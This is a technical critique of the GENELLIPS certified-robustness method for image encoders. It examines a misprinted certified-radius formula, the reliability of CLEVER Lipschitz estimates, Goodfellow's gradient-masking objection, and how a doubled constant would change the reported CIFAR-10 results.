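GENELLIPS starts from FARE-4, a CLIP image encoder introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024) and fine-tuned to keep its features from moving much under attacks of up to 4/255 per pixel. *Robust CLIP* reports that the average squared distance between attacked features and the original encoder's clean ones is 81.9 for FARE-4 and 903.8 for ordinary CLIP. These figures come from attacks, so they don't limit how far the features can move. Emmanouilidis and colleagues add layers that can also stretch distances. They train these layers mainly with a loss from *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020), which gives each class its own few directions in feature space, and add penalties that make the classes rounder and, on ImageNet, closer to Gaussian.

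If $L_x$ bounds the encoder's slope throughout the relevant region around an image, the input radius is $R/L_x$. The argument in the proof supports this formula, but in the theorem's formula $L_x$ multiplies only the square root in the denominator. This overstates the radius by a factor of up to 2 whenever $L_x$ is above 1.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate $L_x$ with CLEVER, a method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018). For a function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant over a ball is the length of its longest gradient there, which CLEVER estimates by sampling. In the original experiments, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and kept the length of the longest gradient from each batch. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these 500 maxima. This is one of the three types of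 distribution that the maxima of large samples can approach, and it has a finite upper end, which CLEVER takes as the Lipschitz constant.

The fitted curve may look right but miss a steep region that none of the samples reached, which is a serious concern in high dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and a random point in a ball of that dimension has a chance of about 4 in 100 trillion of lying more than 1 percent of the radius below the surface. All 512,000 samples will therefore almost certainly lie within the outer 1 percent of the radius. If the function is steepest closer to the image, the samples contain no direct evidence of it.

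CLEVER was designed to estimate a single number, the lead of one class over another, but the encoder has 128 outputs. The GENELLIPS paper doesn't explain how it adapts CLEVER or report the sampling settings.

An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. In the original experiments on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the Euclidean radius that CLEVER estimated to be safe exceeded the size of a successful attack on 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the attacker's target class. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4 percent of images. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small on Inception-v3, but each case is a false certificate if the score is read as a guarantee.

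CLEVER's estimates have been both too low and too high when checked against exact values. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) tested it on networks small enough for the constant to be calculated exactly. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, its estimate was on average 37 percent too low, which would make a radius 59 percent too large. Taking the steepest slope in a random sample was 42 percent too low, so fitting the distribution helped only a little. On synthetic data, CLEVER was 28 percent too high. The methods with proved upper bounds overestimated the constant by 39 to 213 percent on the digit networks, but an overestimate makes the radius smaller, so the guarantee still holds.

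*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found much closer agreement, with CLEVER's estimates on average about 1 percent below those of a validated method. But CLEVER occasionally made large errors. At one point during the training of a network, it gave a constant of about 127, which the validated method showed was wrong, compared with less than 4 at every other point.

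### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gives an example in which CLEVER fails completely. He takes a vulnerable network and adds a first step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network is about as easy to fool as before, but its output is now constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER samples only these zeros, so its robustness estimate is extremely high.

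CLEVER arguably doesn't apply to a function with jumps, because such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. This makes the constant finite, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance that any sample lands on one arbitrarily small. Rounding errors inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and CLEVER doesn't detect when they do.

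Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that their method is for designers who know how the network processes its input. A designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. With the second most likely class as the attacker's target, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with coarse rounding of the pixels, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

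This reply works for masking that the designer knows about, but it doesn't help with steep regions that nobody suspects, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a bound. The general objection still applies to GENELLIPS, although Goodfellow's example doesn't apply directly because GENELLIPS has no rounding step.

### The results, and what an error in the constant would do to them

The table compares GENELLIPS on CIFAR-10 with two of the smoothing methods from the paper. All figures are percentages, and the radii are Euclidean. The last row is calculated from the reported figures, assuming the true constant is twice the estimate for every image. Every radius is then half as large, so the accuracy reported at radius 0.5 is actually the accuracy at 0.25.

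| Method | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv (smoothing with adversarial training) | 86.2 | 81.0 | 54.4 | 34.8 |
| DRT (an ensemble trained with SmoothAdv) | 72.6 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 39.4 |
| GENELLIPS, as reported | 90.1 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 40.5 |
| GENELLIPS, if the true constant is twice the estimate | 90.1 | 78.2 | 40.5 | – |

In the reported results, GENELLIPS leads at every radius, by 18 points at 0.5. If its certified radii were overstated by a factor of 2, it would actually be behind SmoothAdv at 0.25 and about 20 points behind DRT at 0.5. Using the misprinted formula in the experiments could have overstated the radii by nearly that much.

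On ImageNet, GENELLIPS reaches 45.7 percent at radius 1.0 and 31.1 percent at radius 2.0. DensePure, which uses an image generator to remove the noise before the vote, reaches 67.0 and 42.2 percent. But DensePure takes 36.5 minutes per image, compared with 2.7 for GENELLIPS. Ordinary smoothing takes 3.0 minutes, so GENELLIPS is only about 10 percent quicker. The latent radius comes from a formula and should take almost no time, so most of the 2.7 minutes probably goes to sampling gradients for CLEVER.

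These percentages aren't directly comparable with certified accuracy from other methods. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as being able to establish robustness by computation, up to a stated level of confidence, and CLEVER provides no such level. *LipNeXt*'s 22.4 percent at radius 1 on ImageNet is about half the figure for GENELLIPS, but it is computed from a proved constant.

Replacing the estimated Lipschitz constant with a proved bound would make the input radius a real certificate, but FARE-4 is a transformer, and useful Lipschitz bounds for transformers are hard to prove. An easier check is to attack the test images within their claimed radii, since a single success would show that a radius is wrong. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report attacks only on synthetic Gaussian data, where there is no encoder and so no Lipschitz constant to estimate.
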